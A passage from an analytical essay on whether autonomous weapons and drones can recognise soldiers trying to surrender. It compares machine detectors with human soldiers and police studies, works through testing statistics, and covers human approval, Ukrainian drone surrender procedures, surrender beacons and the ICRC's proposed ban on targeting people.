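|---|---|---|
| 900 people with both hands up | 90 (10%) | 9 (1%) |
| 100 people with one hand up | 10 (10%) | 40 (40%) |
| Total | 100 | 49 |

The software passes the empirical standard easily, because it halves the number of deaths. But a wounded man is four times as likely to die as before, and he could fairly complain that an attentive soldier would have understood him. A consequentialist would reply that refusing the software leads to 51 more deaths.

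The saving also assumes that the number of attacks stays the same. An army may attack more often if drones are cheap and put none of its own soldiers at risk. With three times as many encounters, the software would miss 147 people, more than the soldiers did.

Requiring near perfection can also do harm. An army barred from using a drone that misses 1% of surrenders might fire artillery instead, and a shell can't detect any. This is a good argument against the strictest standard if artillery really is the alternative, but a weak one if the army could send the same drone with an operator watching the video.

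### The case for comparing machines with real soldiers

*Beyond the Ban*, by Trabucco and Heller of the University of Copenhagen, argues that the debate has examined the limits of machines closely and largely ignored those of soldiers. It reports that American forces destroyed 27 of the 35 armoured vehicles the United States lost in the 1991 Gulf War. Noise, heat, lack of sleep and fear make soldiers worse at identifying what they see. Soldiers also tend to assume unknown vehicles are the enemy's, and people holding a gun are more likely to see guns in others' hands.

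Their main example comes from Afghanistan, where a group of women and girls were cutting grass with sickles. American soldiers who knew of earlier attacks in the area mistook the sickles for guns. They also mistook the women for men, because the women had removed their headscarves to carry the grass. The soldiers killed one of the group and injured four others.

Machines don't tire or fear for their lives, so Trabucco and Heller expect them to outperform soldiers eventually, at least in some situations, including surrender. In their view, recognising surrender doesn't require sensitivity to context, only identifying actions such as raising the hands or a white flag, and machines will be able to do that if they can't already.

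Heller argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and controls his emotions. Real soldiers can't reliably tell what others intend either, he says, and if they were good at spotting feigned surrender, fighters would have stopped using it long ago. Many of those who kill in war, such as bomber and artillery crews, never see their targets.

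This is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes that soldiers recognise surrender reliably. But evidence that soldiers do it badly doesn't show that machines do it better, and Trabucco and Heller accept that nobody has done the research needed to compare them. As one example of machine performance, they cite a security system that detects weapons with nearly 95% accuracy on people walking through a doorway, where the distance and angle are fixed, unlike on a battlefield.

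Their claim about context is too simple, since someone with raised hands outside a trench may be surrendering, while someone with raised hands on a ladder is probably climbing. Software can also be biased even though it feels no fear. Mismatched backgrounds misled the model in Cho and colleagues' test, and software trained mostly on pictures of fighters may likewise be biased towards classifying people as fighters.

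Trabucco and Heller suggest that if a machine can't tell who is protected, its makers could restrict it to unquestionably lawful targets. This works for a category such as tanks, as opposed to trucks, but not for surrender, because a soldier in uniform is unquestionably a lawful target until he raises his hands.

Heller's evidence also does not match his standard. He quotes two critics of autonomous weapons who ask a machine to do at least as well as "a competent and conscientious human soldier", and he treats matching human soldiers as the relevant test. The quoted wording describes Sparrow's reasonable expectation standard, but most of Heller's evidence concerns tired, frightened and biased soldiers. A machine that outperformed them would meet only the empirical standard.

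Even the empirical standard requires choosing which human to compare the system with. A rifleman ten metres from a surrendering man sees the man's face and may be afraid of him. A drone operator sees the same few pixels as the software, but isn't in danger. For a drone, the operator is the better comparison because the software would replace him.

### What tests of police officers found

No published study appears to measure how often soldiers in combat attack people who are surrendering. The closest evidence comes from staged encounters with police officers, and the results vary widely.

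Blair, Pollock and colleagues (2011), in *Reasonableness and Reaction Time*, recruited 24 people with police experience, most of them members of tactical teams. Each officer entered ten classrooms in turn. In each room a volunteer held a pistol, either down at their side or against their own head. The officer stood about three metres away with a gun already aimed and ordered the volunteer to drop the weapon. The researchers had told four in five volunteers to try to shoot the officer, and the rest surrendered. Both sides used wax training rounds.

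In the 48 encounters where someone surrendered, the officers did not shoot that person. They were much less successful at protecting themselves. Measured from the attacker's first movement, attackers took an average of 0.38 seconds to fire and officers took 0.39 seconds. The officers fired first in only 39% of the 159 usable exchanges.

With 0 errors in 48, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. Even that limit is optimistic, because only six volunteers played the surrendering suspects and each officer met two of them. The researchers also excluded one exchange in which an officer fired before the suspect had moved. That suspect had been told to shoot, but the officer couldn't have known that.

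Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012), in *Shoot or don't shoot?*, found many more errors. They showed 36 police officers videos of suspects who appeared suddenly and either fired a gun or surrendered with empty hands. In half of the test, a small cannon fired plastic pellets at the officers to make them anxious. According to *The Anxiety Bias*, a tactical research blog's summary of the study, each officer faced 48 suspects with the cannon off and 48 with it on. The officers shot about 12% of the surrendering suspects when it was off and about 18% when it was on.

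The two studies' results probably differ because the officers had different amounts of time. The officers in Blair and colleagues' study watched one person, whose pistol they could already see, and waited for a movement. Those in the video test had to react to someone who had just come out from behind an object. A soldier clearing a trench may be closer to the situation in the video test, but the operator of a hovering drone is in neither situation.

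Neither study frightened its participants very much. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of 15 eye-tracking studies, describes one exercise with an armed attacker in which officers' average heart rate rose from 86 to 181 beats a minute. Real danger might therefore produce more errors than pellets did. But it could also make people more careful, since real shootings have consequences. A study of police cadets, also called *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, cites research on Norwegian officers who tended to hold their fire in real confrontations until someone attacked. The same study found that teaching the cadets where to look improved their decisions, so the human standard isn't fixed either.

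A detector that misses 5% of surrenders would be much better than soldiers if they wrongly shoot 12% of surrendering people, but much worse if they wrongly shoot 1%. The existing tests don't rule out either rate for soldiers in combat.

### Seeing, judging and choosing

Better vision can only correct errors that come from not seeing. In the pellet experiment, anxiety made officers shoot more surrendering suspects but barely changed where they looked. According to *The Anxiety Bias*, they fired their mistaken shots about a tenth of a second sooner than their correct ones, which suggests that they acted on what they expected instead of waiting to see whether the suspect had a gun.

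*Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior* (2012) similarly found that officers under threat fired earlier at an approaching suspect, although their estimates of his distance didn't change. Heller cites experiments by the psychologist Joshua Correll and colleagues in which participants could tell armed men from unarmed ones equally well whatever the men's race, but needed less certainty before shooting a black man.

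Officers who shoot too soon need more time or a better reason to wait, rather than sharper eyesight. A drone can wait because it has no crew to protect, but engineers have to choose to use that advantage. A weapon's firing threshold is equivalent to how sure an officer must be before shooting, and a commander who sets it too low would reproduce the officers' mistake in every drone.

Some soldiers recognise a surrender and attack anyway. In February 2007, the crew of a US Apache helicopter in Iraq were pursuing two men after a mortar attack. The men got out of their truck, and the crew radioed that the men wanted to surrender. A military lawyer advised that nobody can surrender to an aircraft, a view Buchan rejects, and the crew killed the two men. This account comes from a brief entry in US military logs that WikiLeaks published in 2010, so it leaves out much of what the crew saw.

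Even excellent computer vision would not have saved these men if the software's developers had followed the same lawyer's advice. They would have had no reason to include a surrender detector, or would have programmed the weapon to ignore its output. The lawyer advised one crew about two men, but a rule in software applies to everyone the weapon encounters until somebody changes it.

Other soldiers kill prisoners out of anger or contempt, as the German officer at Malmedy may have done. Software has no anger, which is probably the strongest argument for machines. But a commander who wants no prisoners could switch the detector off, and no soldier would be at the trigger to refuse the order or report him.

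The method of attack can also leave soldiers no chance to surrender. In February 1991, American armoured units breaking through Iraqi lines used armoured earthmovers and tanks fitted with ploughs to fill in trenches with soldiers still inside. Many other Iraqis surrendered. Nobody knows how many died, although one brigade commander told *Newsday* that for all he knew it was thousands.

The US Defense Department defended the operation in a 1992 report to Congress, arguing that a soldier who fights until the last possible moment takes a risk, because his enemy may not see him surrender, may not understand, or may be unable to stop the assault. That is a reasonable description of battle, but the Americans had chosen a method that made all three failures more likely, because a man at the bottom of a collapsing trench has very little time to show his hands and the driver of a closed vehicle has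 a poor view of them.

These cases make the empirical standard less attractive. Soldiers' record includes massacres, bad legal advice and brutal tactics as well as honest mistakes. A machine could have a better overall record and still be much worse than an ordinary soldier at seeing that a man has his hands up. Any comparison should therefore count each kind of failure separately.

### How long the weapon is on its own

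How reliable the detector must be also depends on how recently a person checked the target. Sparrow describes a weapon as on a "tight leash" if it hits soon after release and chooses among a few targets that somebody is watching at launch. The person launching it can check for surrender, so the weapon may not need to.

Sparrow gives the example of a torpedo, which can take up to forty minutes to reach a distant ship. The crew might surrender before it arrives. If they had given no sign of surrender at launch, Sparrow says, their deaths would be a tragedy but not a war crime, and whoever fired the torpedo would bear no moral responsibility for them.

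A weapon on a "long leash" may travel or wait for hours and attack targets that nobody had in mind at launch. Sparrow imagines an undersea drone programmed to attack all military shipping in a wide area. Its targets have more time to surrender, and no person has looked at any of them.

The difference can be very large. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2% of the soldiers in an area surrender each hour. If a person checks a soldier and launches a missile that takes ten seconds to arrive, the chance that he surrenders in that time is about 1 in 18,000. For a weapon that has been circling for hours, what matters is how many of the people below it have already surrendered. If *r* is the share of fighters who surrender each hour, *w* is the average number of hours before someone collects them, and new fighters keep arriving to replace them, that share settles at about

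$$\frac{rw}{1+rw}$$

About 1% of the people in the area have surrendered if troops collect prisoners within half an hour, and about 17% if collection takes ten hours, as it might far behind the front. Sparrow notes that the risk does not simply grow with the weapon's time in the air, because prisoners leave the battlefield. Under the formula, the risk depends heavily on how soon they leave.

The circling weapon's detector would have to miss fewer than 1 in 180 surrendering people in the first case, and fewer than 1 in 3,000 in the second, for the weapon to be as safe for them as the ten-second missile is without a detector.

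A short flight time is not enough to ensure tight human control. If an officer launches that missile using a picture taken twenty minutes earlier, the target has had twenty minutes to surrender, not just the ten seconds of flight.

Like the ICRC, Sparrow sees a possible conflict with the ban on denying quarter, in his case for weapons on a long leash. The person who launches such a weapon knows, or should know, that it may fail to recognise people who are trying to surrender, but probably doesn't want them to die. The launch may be lawful if the ban only forbids deliberately denying people the chance to surrender. But if the ban requires an army to protect that chance, using a weapon that often misses surrenders probably breaks it. Attackers need not invite anyone to surrender before they fire, which gives some support to the narrower reading.

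If an autonomous weapon is just a weapon, launching it means attacking everything it might strike. Sparrow argues that the more possible targets it has, the more likely it is that one of them has surrendered, however good its detector is. Treating the weapon as a platform that makes its own attacks, like a ship or an aircraft, would avoid this conclusion, but then there may be nobody to hold responsible when it kills someone who has surrendered.

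Landmines and sea mines raise similar questions, since they can explode long after the people who laid them have left. A 1997 treaty bans anti-personnel mines, and a 1907 treaty bans free-floating contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour. The law still permits anti-tank mines and some moored sea mines, none of which can recognise surrender. Sparrow concludes that the comparison doesn't settle the matter.

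A loitering drone is more dangerous than a mine in one respect, because it may come to a soldier who has surrendered and stayed where he is. On the other hand, a drone can carry a surrender detector and fly home after an hour. Sparrow is undecided about weapons that might strike people months after launch, whether or not they have surrendered. He can see a case for using them if the risk is low enough, but he still feels that launching one would be wrong.

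### Surrender after lock-on

Once some weapons lock on to a target, their software follows that person or vehicle until impact and may no longer check what the person is doing. If he then drops his rifle and raises his hands, the tracker may keep following him.

Sparrow sees no ethical problem in a torpedo that can't detect a surrender and turn away, though he might wish it could. The case for excusing a drone is weaker. A torpedo finds a ship by sound, whereas a drone diving at a man has a camera that may show his hands more clearly as it gets closer. Additional Protocol I requires an army to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target has special protection. It would be odd if a developer could escape that duty by switching off the software that would make the protection apparent.

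There seems to be no good reason to stop checking for surrender until it is too late for the drone to turn away. An operator can sometimes steer a laser-guided missile aside in its last seconds, so some existing weapons already allow a change of mind after launch.

If the system keeps checking for surrender after lock-on, a feigned surrender could stop an attack already under way. A designer might therefore want stronger evidence of surrender at that stage than before lock-on, but a person trying to surrender has only a few seconds to provide it.

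### How many surrenders a test needs

The earlier figure of 300 faultless cases for a 1% claim comes from a short calculation. If a detector misses a share *m* of surrenders, and the cases are independent, it will recognise all of *n* surrenders with probability

$$(1-m)^n$$

To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below *m*, the developer needs to test the detector on about 3/*m* cases without a miss. A detector with a miss rate of *m* would have only about a 5% chance of doing that. The table gives the approximate number of cases needed, and how many more are needed if the detector misses somebody during the test.

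| Claimed miss rate | Cases needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 60 | 95 | 125 |
| Below 1% | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |

The detector has to be much better than the claim to pass. One with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without a miss. Repeated attempts, however, make it easier to pass by luck. If a company tests ten versions, each with a true miss rate of 1%, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass, and the company might report only that one.

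These numbers apply to each set of conditions separately, because a detector that works at noon may fail at night. Three levels of light, three distances and three amounts of cover make 27 combinations. Testing all of them would take about 8,100 surrenders for the 1% claim and 81,000 for the 0.1% claim. Statisticians could reduce these totals by assuming that performance changes smoothly from one condition to the next, but a detector can fail suddenly when an arm takes up only a few pixels in the image. Each major change to the software would also require a new test.

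The cases must be independent too, and clips of the same actor are not. If a detector recognises one of his surrenders, it will probably recognise the next. With *k* clips of each actor, and a correlation of *ρ* between the results for the same actor, *n* clips are worth only about

$$\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If 30 actors surrender ten times each and the correlation is 0.5, the 300 clips are worth about 55. A perfect score would then support a claim of about 5%, not 1%.

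Testing the empirical standard can take far fewer cases than testing for near perfection. If soldiers actually miss 12% of surrenders and the software misses 6%, about 350 cases for each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For near perfection, even 3,000 cases without an error would not rule out one death in every thousand surrenders. The comparison with humans would be fairer if drone operators watched the same clips as the software, with the same time limit.

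### Why staged surrenders may not be enough

Almost all of these cases would have to be staged, and people behave differently when their lives are not in danger. In the staged exchanges run by Blair and colleagues, officers hit the suspect 88% of the time. In 271 real shooting incidents in Philadelphia that the researchers cite, police missed in 51%. The staged task was simpler, with good light and a stationary target three metres away, but a staged surrender would also be simpler than a real one.

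An actor told to surrender is uninjured and knows what the signal should look like, so he raises his hands fully, holds them there and faces the camera. A real soldier may be wounded, deaf from an explosion or lying under a friend's body. He may start to raise his hands, duck when something explodes, and start again. If the director discards clips where the surrender looks unclear, the test will leave out the people the software is most likely to miss.

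Staging would be better if the director told actors what has happened to them instead of what to do with their arms, made them run and carry loads first, and surprised them with noise. The test should also keep the unclear clips, with several people judging each one independently. These changes wouldn't show how often each kind of surrender happens in war, so the overall miss rate would still depend on the director's guess about those frequencies.

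Armies could collect real cases by running the detector on drones that people control, without letting it affect the weapon. Reviewers could then examine the recordings where the software and the operator disagreed. But if they examined only the surrenders that operators had accepted, they would never learn about those that both the software and the operator had missed. To find those, they would also need to review recordings of people the operators had killed, which armies have the least reason to show outsiders.

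## Human approval, agreed signals and limits on use

An army that doubts its software recognises gestures correctly can have a person approve each attack, arrange a surrender signal that is easier to recognise, or use the weapon only against targets such as radars and tanks. Ukraine already uses drones controlled by people to accept surrenders. In November 2026, governments met in Geneva to discuss whether to restrict what autonomous weapons may attack.

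### Approval before each attack

In the simplest arrangement, the software finds a possible target and sends the video to an operator, and the weapon attacks only if the operator approves. A person can usually recognise cases that a posture rule gets wrong, such as someone climbing a ladder, carrying a load overhead or surrendering with a wounded arm.

Sparrow points out that this works only if an operator reviews every attack beforehand. An operator who reviewed only the cases flagged as doubtful would never see a surrendering man whom the software had confidently misread. In the earlier example of 1,000 encounters, the detector gave 68 alerts, 19 of them genuine, and missed one surrendering person. An operator who saw only the alerts could save those 19 people but not the person the detector missed.

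Having a human operator approve an attack doesn't make the image clearer. If a man is six pixels tall or smoke hides his arms, his hands are as hard for the operator to make out as for the software to detect. The operator may know more about the situation, for instance from a radio message that a nearby platoon wants to surrender. If his orders allow it, he can also refuse to attack when he can't tell whether the man is surrendering.

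A diving drone leaves its operator little time to respond to a surrender. If the video reaches him 0.2 seconds late, he takes a second to recognise raised hands and press a button, and his command takes another 0.1 seconds to arrive, 1.3 seconds have passed before the drone starts to turn. It then needs about 0.55 seconds to move three metres off course. The man surrendering must therefore have his hands up at least 1.85 seconds before impact, when a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour is still 51 metres away. With the better of the two cameras described earlier, an operator who needs the same 30 pixels as the software can read a posture from 100 metres. A gesture made within 1.75 seconds of the drone reaching that distance could still save the man. With the cheaper camera, the operator can read a posture only from 12 metres, and the drone will hit before any command can turn it.

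Armies also want each operator to handle more machines. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First* reports a combat mission of nearly 20 kilometres by a Ukrainian robot and lists a lighter workload for operators among the benefits. If one person supervised 20 armed drones and each found a possible target every two minutes, a request for approval would arrive every six seconds. An operator who needed ten seconds to study each video would keep falling further behind and might start approving attacks after a glance.

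Sparrow also objects that requiring human approval removes two of the main attractions of autonomous weapons, which are that they can work where radio links fail and can make decisions faster than people. A weapon that needs this approval also isn't autonomous by the usual definition.

Mykola Zinkevych, who commands a Ukrainian unit of armed ground robots, says a human must always make the final decision, because nobody can be sure that AI will tell a friend from an enemy or that it won't malfunction. Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko interviewed him for *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, a CNN report from April 2026.

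### Attacks that continue without a link

An operator can also have only a veto, which means the weapon attacks unless he stops it. If the enemy jams the radio link, a weapon that needs approval can't attack, but one that only allows a veto can still attack and nobody can stop it. According to the ICRC, operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. Most of those weapons attack objects such as missiles and radars, so losing the veto for a few seconds matters less than it would with a weapon that attacks soldiers.

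Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, describes small semi-autonomous drones in Ukraine with a "last-mile" capability, in which AI takes over the controls for the final approach. These drones can finish an attack even if jamming cuts the link to the operator. Qubit gives no figures for how often this happens, and Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information doesn't always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack.

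When the operator of such a drone approves a strike, he cannot account for a surrender that happens after he last sees the target. The earlier estimate of about a 1 in 18,000 chance of surrender during a missile's ten-second flight assumed that soldiers surrender at a steady rate through the day. But a man who notices a drone diving at him has a strong reason to raise his hands immediately, and the operator might already have lost the link by then. If one man in 20 did so, the chance would be 900 times as high.

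It is unclear whether any maker of such weapons offers a function that recognises surrender. Enikos.gr's *Βίντεο* gives the Ukrainian company DevDroid's description of one of its armed ground robots. The description includes a remote-controlled machine gun and AI for finding targets, but not surrender recognition.

### Surrender by appointment

Ukraine has a way of taking surrenders by drone that depends very little on reading gestures. Jasutis and colleagues describe the procedure, which a project called "I Want to Live" runs for Russian soldiers:

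1. The soldier calls a hotline. The staff record his personal details and pass them to government bodies and special military units.
2. He receives instructions and the coordinates of a meeting place.
3. He goes there and waits for the drone. When he can see it, he raises his hands.
4. The drone's operator moves it up and down to show that he has accepted the surrender.
5. The drone leads him slowly to Ukrainian soldiers, who take him prisoner. If he loses sight of it, he waits for another one.

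Other drones carry loudspeakers over Russian positions and play a recorded invitation to surrender.

In January 2023, the project's spokesman said the hotline had received 200 to 300 calls a day since September. He put the total number of requests to surrender, including those sent by other means such as Telegram, at more than 4,000. There must have been around 20,000 calls, so apparently either most were not requests to surrender or the same people rang repeatedly. Neither figure measures how many soldiers met a drone and followed it to safety, though Jasutis and colleagues call the initiative a great success.

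Most of the benefit comes from agreeing on a time and place for surrender. On a battlefield where 2% of people are surrendering, 28% of the 95% detector's alerts are correct. If 90% of the people who come to the meeting place at the agreed time are surrendering, more than 99% of its alerts there are correct. But about a third of the people it classifies as not surrendering would in fact be surrendering, because most people there are. Forbidding attacks around the meeting place would be much safer than letting a detector choose whom to attack there.

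The drone's reply, moving up and down, also helps because it shows the soldier that somebody has seen him. Without it, a soldier who raises his hands to a drone normally can't tell whether anybody has noticed, so he may lower them, run, or reach for something to wave. If he then follows the drone across open ground, the operator can see that he has understood the exchange and is walking away from his own side. Software could run the same exchange by moving the drone and checking whether the man follows. If he didn't, this would prove little, because he might be wounded or might never have heard of the signal.

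The procedure doesn't help a soldier whom an attack drone surprises in a trench. He needs a phone and a chance to slip away, and he has to time it well because the battery of the drone meeting him doesn't last long. Other drone units in the area also have to know about the meeting, or one of them may attack him on his way. But the more people know the place, the more likely the soldier's own side will find out and shell it, or send a drone there to catch deserters.

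Soldiers have also surrendered to a drone without arranging it beforehand. In 1991, the US Navy flew Pioneer drones from the battleship USS *Missouri* to find targets for the ship's guns. When one flew low over Faylaka Island, near Kuwait City, to survey the damage from a bombardment, several Iraqi soldiers signalled that they wanted to surrender. Coalition troops landed on the island and captured them. The surrender depended on somebody watching the video, understanding the signal and being able to send troops.

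For the Russian side, Jasutis and colleagues mention only text messages. The Russian state news agency TASS reported in November 2022 that Russian drone operators were sending Ukrainian soldiers messages calling on them to lay down their arms. Inviting soldiers to surrender doesn't establish that Russia has a procedure for surrendering to a drone.

### Surrenders to ground robots

In January 2026, DevDroid published a video that appears to show three Russian soldiers surrendering to its Droid TW-7.62, a ground robot with a machine gun. Kohlmaier (2026), in *Ukrainian combat robot captures Russian soldiers*, places the scene near Pokrovsk and says nobody can independently verify the footage. The men come out of a shelter with their hands raised, walk towards the robot, take off their equipment and lie down. One of them is bleeding. The robot has AI that helps find targets, but a human operator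 controls it remotely. Kohlmaier couldn't tell from the video whether any Ukrainian soldiers were nearby.

Jauns.lv's *Krievu okupanti padodas ukraiņu sauszemes robotam* adds that small attack drones had been attacking the men beforehand. Operators watched the men through a drone as well as the robot, and the men then went to Ukrainian positions, where soldiers took them prisoner. So the men were probably responding to the drone attacks as much as to the robot.

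The sequence would have been difficult for simple software. In Enikos.gr's version, the men wore white in the snow, lay on the ground as the robot approached, stood up with their hands raised and lay down again. A posture rule that used only the last half-second of video could have switched results several times, although the men were surrendering throughout. When they took off their equipment, their hands went to places where a soldier might carry a grenade. The operator evidently understood this as part of the surrender.

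There were earlier reports of robots capturing soldiers in combat, although Enikos.gr calls this robot the first known to do so. Soha's *Ukraine tung vũ khí đáng sợ*, citing *Forbes*, describes the surrender to this robot as apparently the first on video, though not the first to happen. Kottasová and colleagues report one from the summer of 2025, in which two Russians with their hands in the air followed orders with no human captors in sight, while a pilot miles away controlled the ground robots and drones. Zinkevych, whose unit carried out the mission, said it had taken the position without firing a shot. He also claimed that nobody had previously stormed a position and taken prisoners without infantry, which the reporters found hard to corroborate.

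In October 2026, Ukraine made a much larger claim, saying it had captured more than 250 Russian soldiers in an operation that used armoured vehicles packed with explosives, and armed robots it had dropped more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, report that operators controlled the robots from command centres deep in Ukrainian-held territory. The Ukrainian army's video shows dozens of men walking through a forest in single file. CNN could not verify the video or the claim, though some prominent Russian military bloggers were demanding answers about reports of the surrenders.

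The footage shows human captors guarding the column and doesn't show anyone surrendering to a robot. Some of the prisoners say they had run out of food and had been eating bark and grass. Robots may have helped cut off their supplies, but that would not mean 250 people surrendered to machines.

None of these reports mentions software that recognised a surrender. People watched the video, and in the January case the men came close to the camera, moved slowly and did everything they could to make themselves understood. The cases suggest that soldiers will make the same gestures to a machine as to a person if they expect somebody to be watching, but they may not bother if they think the machine is acting alone.

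Ground robots could also make it easier to hold prisoners until troops arrive. A small drone has to leave within an hour, but Ukraine's Third Army Corps says one robot with a machine gun helped to hold a position for 45 days, recharging only every two days. Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert at the Royal United Services Institute in London, thinks ground robots would probably struggle to hold territory. They would certainly struggle to search prisoners or bandage their wounds.

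Armies and manufacturers choose which videos to publish, and they prefer successes. President Volodymyr Zelensky claimed that drones and robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months, but only a handful of surrenders have been published. Many of those missions delivered supplies or evacuated the wounded, but outsiders still can't know how often a soldier raised his hands and the operator failed to notice, or noticed and fired. None of these reports describes a person being killed while surrendering to a drone or robot, though a unit that had done this would have little reason to publish the recording.

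Failures sometimes become public. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports a November assault that Russian drones defeated.

The recordings could still help engineers. Ukraine is training AI for its drones and robots on real battlefield data, and footage of real surrenders would usefully supplement staged scenes, though it would mostly show surrenders that an operator had recognised.

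### Surrender beacons

Sparrow considers replacing the surrender gesture with an electronic signal. Under an international agreement, every military unit would carry a beacon that could transmit a standard surrender message on a standard frequency, and autonomous weapons would spare anyone who switched one on. A radio receiver works in darkness and smoke, and detecting the signal does not require interpreting what a person is doing.

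Sparrow finds the idea plausible for ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles, which have room for the equipment and could also use it to surrender to people. Ships could use similar beacons to announce that they had become hospital ships. It is harder to imagine every infantry unit in the world carrying a beacon, let alone every soldier. Sparrow thinks it wildly implausible that militias and insurgents would have the resources, though they have the same right to surrender as anyone else in the fighting.

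The proposal would remove the need for weapons to recognise gestures only if the agreement also made the beacon the only valid way to surrender. A soldier who had lost his beacon, or whose battery was flat, could then do nothing to stop an autonomous weapon from attacking him. Sparrow is undecided whether this would be acceptable. It seems to conflict with the ban on denying quarter, because the weapon might attack people who any human observer could see were surrendering. But no army can guarantee that every attempt to surrender will succeed, so designers have arguably done enough once they provide a signal that weapons can receive.

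The second argument is weaker than it looks because soldiers sometimes miss a surrender by accident, while a weapon built to this rule would be designed to disregard raised hands. The rule would also contradict Article 41, which doesn't prescribe any particular signal.

An army could instead treat the beacon as an additional signal. The table uses invented figures to show the share of surrendering people that a weapon would miss if 60% of them had a working beacon whose signal it could receive. The camera misses 5% of people in clear air and 60% in smoke, as before, and is equally likely to miss people with and without beacons.

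| What the weapon accepts as surrender | Missed in clear air | Missed in smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Gestures only | 5% | 60% |
| Beacons only | 40% | 40% |
| Either | 2% | 24% |

In clear air, a weapon that accepted only beacons would be eight times as dangerous to surrendering people as one that accepted only gestures. Accepting either signal is better in both conditions, but the weapon would still need a camera and software that can recognise gestures. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because a badly wounded person is harder to recognise and less able to switch on a beacon.

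Beacons are also easy to abuse. A soldier can fake surrender by switching one on, just as he can by raising his hands, and an army could scatter hundreds of transmitters across a battlefield to stop the enemy's weapons from firing. Engineers could give each beacon a secret code so that weapons would ignore copies. But unlike the codes that armies use to identify their own aircraft, these would have to be recognisable to the enemy, so both sides would have to trust whoever issued them. Soldiers could still fake surrender with genuine beacons, including ones taken from the dead.

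Jamming would cause the opposite error. Both sides in Ukraine jam radio signals to stop drones, and a unit that jammed the beacon frequency would prevent its own soldiers from using the beacon to surrender. Some commanders might want that, and a commander with a radio receiver could also find out which of his soldiers had tried to surrender.

Even a genuine signal has to be matched to the person who sent it. If the beacon's position is accurate only to within ten metres, the weapon can't identify which of three men in a trench switched it on. It would have to spare all three or go back to using camera images of their hands to detect surrender.

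The ICRC warns that hacking, spoofing and other deception make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. It says that anyone who uses such a weapon must understand how it would react to such deception. If soldiers used a beacon to signal surrender, a commander would need to know what the weapon does when it receives no signal, a copied one, or several at once.

### Targets that rarely surrender

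The need to recognise surrender largely disappears if the weapon attacks only things that can't surrender. Sparrow considers a weapon that attacks only unmanned systems, but in 2015 he thought armies would have little incentive to develop autonomous weapons if they could use them only against other autonomous weapons. There are now many more unmanned targets. According to Soha, Ukraine aimed to build more than 20,000 ground robots in 2026, and the Russians used their own robots against the assault by 28 Ukrainian ones. A weapon limited to such targets would be useful in Ukraine today. It would still have to distinguish an unmanned vehicle from one with a driver, and a robot that carries supplies may also be carrying a wounded man.

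Another option is to let the weapon attack only people who are firing at that moment. Sparrow expects soldiers would soon learn to stop firing whenever the weapon came near. It would then usefully suppress enemy fire without killing anyone, but it couldn't attack troops who were moving into position.

John Canning, an early American advocate of restricting autonomous weapons, suggested aiming at the enemy's weapons instead of the people holding them. He imagined a machine that would destroy rifles with a diamond-tipped saw. Sparrow doubts this would work in practice, and notes that nearly anything powerful enough to disable an artillery piece or a ship's gun can kill the crew. Supposedly non-lethal weapons such as rubber bullets and gas don't solve the problem either, because they sometimes kill and because people who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked even with those.

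Sparrow prefers to confine autonomous weapons to kinds of warfare in which surrender is easier to recognise. A tank crew usually surrenders by turning the turret to the rear, opening the hatches and climbing out onto the tank or standing beside it. A submarine crew can surface, fly a white flag and gather on deck or in boats. Ships use flags and lights, which machines can already read fairly well. Air-to-air combat has no widely agreed way to surrender, so he thinks the problem of recognising surrender hardly arises there, although a pilot may still want to give up.

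The best example is the American Mk 60 CAPTOR, a sea mine that released a torpedo at enemy submarines. It targeted only submerged submarines, so it did not need to detect surrender when a crew surfaced to give up. It could still have attacked a crew that stayed submerged and announced its surrender by underwater telephone, a signal the mine was not built to recognise.

Designers could look for similar categories on land. A weapon that attacked only moving vehicles would spare a crew that stopped and got out. One that homed in on radar signals would lose its target when the operators switched the radar off, unless it had stored the position. Crews could exploit this by stopping or switching off until the weapon had gone, but they would be out of action in the meantime.

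Restricting a weapon to attacking only tanks does less to protect surrendering crews, because a tank with its crew sitting on top, hands raised, still has the shape and heat of a tank. The weapon would kill the crew even though it was aiming at the tank, so it would need to check for a reversed turret, open hatches and people on the hull.

### The proposed ban on targeting people

The ICRC published its detailed position in October 2025 and updated it in December. It wants a treaty to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects the user can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars, and only where no civilians are present. The treaty would also limit how long each weapon operates, how large an area it covers and how many attacks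 it makes. A person would have to be able to supervise it and switch it off where feasible.

The distinction between people and objects follows from the ICRC's view that whoever activates the weapon must judge in advance whether every attack it might make would be lawful. This is manageable if the target's legal status is unlikely to change before the strike, as with a warship. But a soldier can become protected within seconds by raising his hands or being wounded, and the person who activated the weapon doesn't know which soldier it will find.

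The ICRC also claims that only people can reliably judge the context of a gesture, citing Sparrow's article, which was already ten years old and did not rule out machines learning to do so. Future tests could disprove this claim. The argument about judging attacks in advance would be harder to overturn, but a commander who knew that his weapon recognised nearly all surrenders could still say much more about its possible attacks than one whose weapon recognised none.

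The main argument against a ban comes from Trabucco and Heller's comparison with soldiers. If machines eventually recognise surrender better than frightened riflemen do, a treaty that forbids machines to attack people could lead to more deaths. The ICRC addresses a different concern, military usefulness, by pointing out that bans on anti-personnel weapons have not stopped armies from developing similar weapons against objects, such as anti-vehicle mines.

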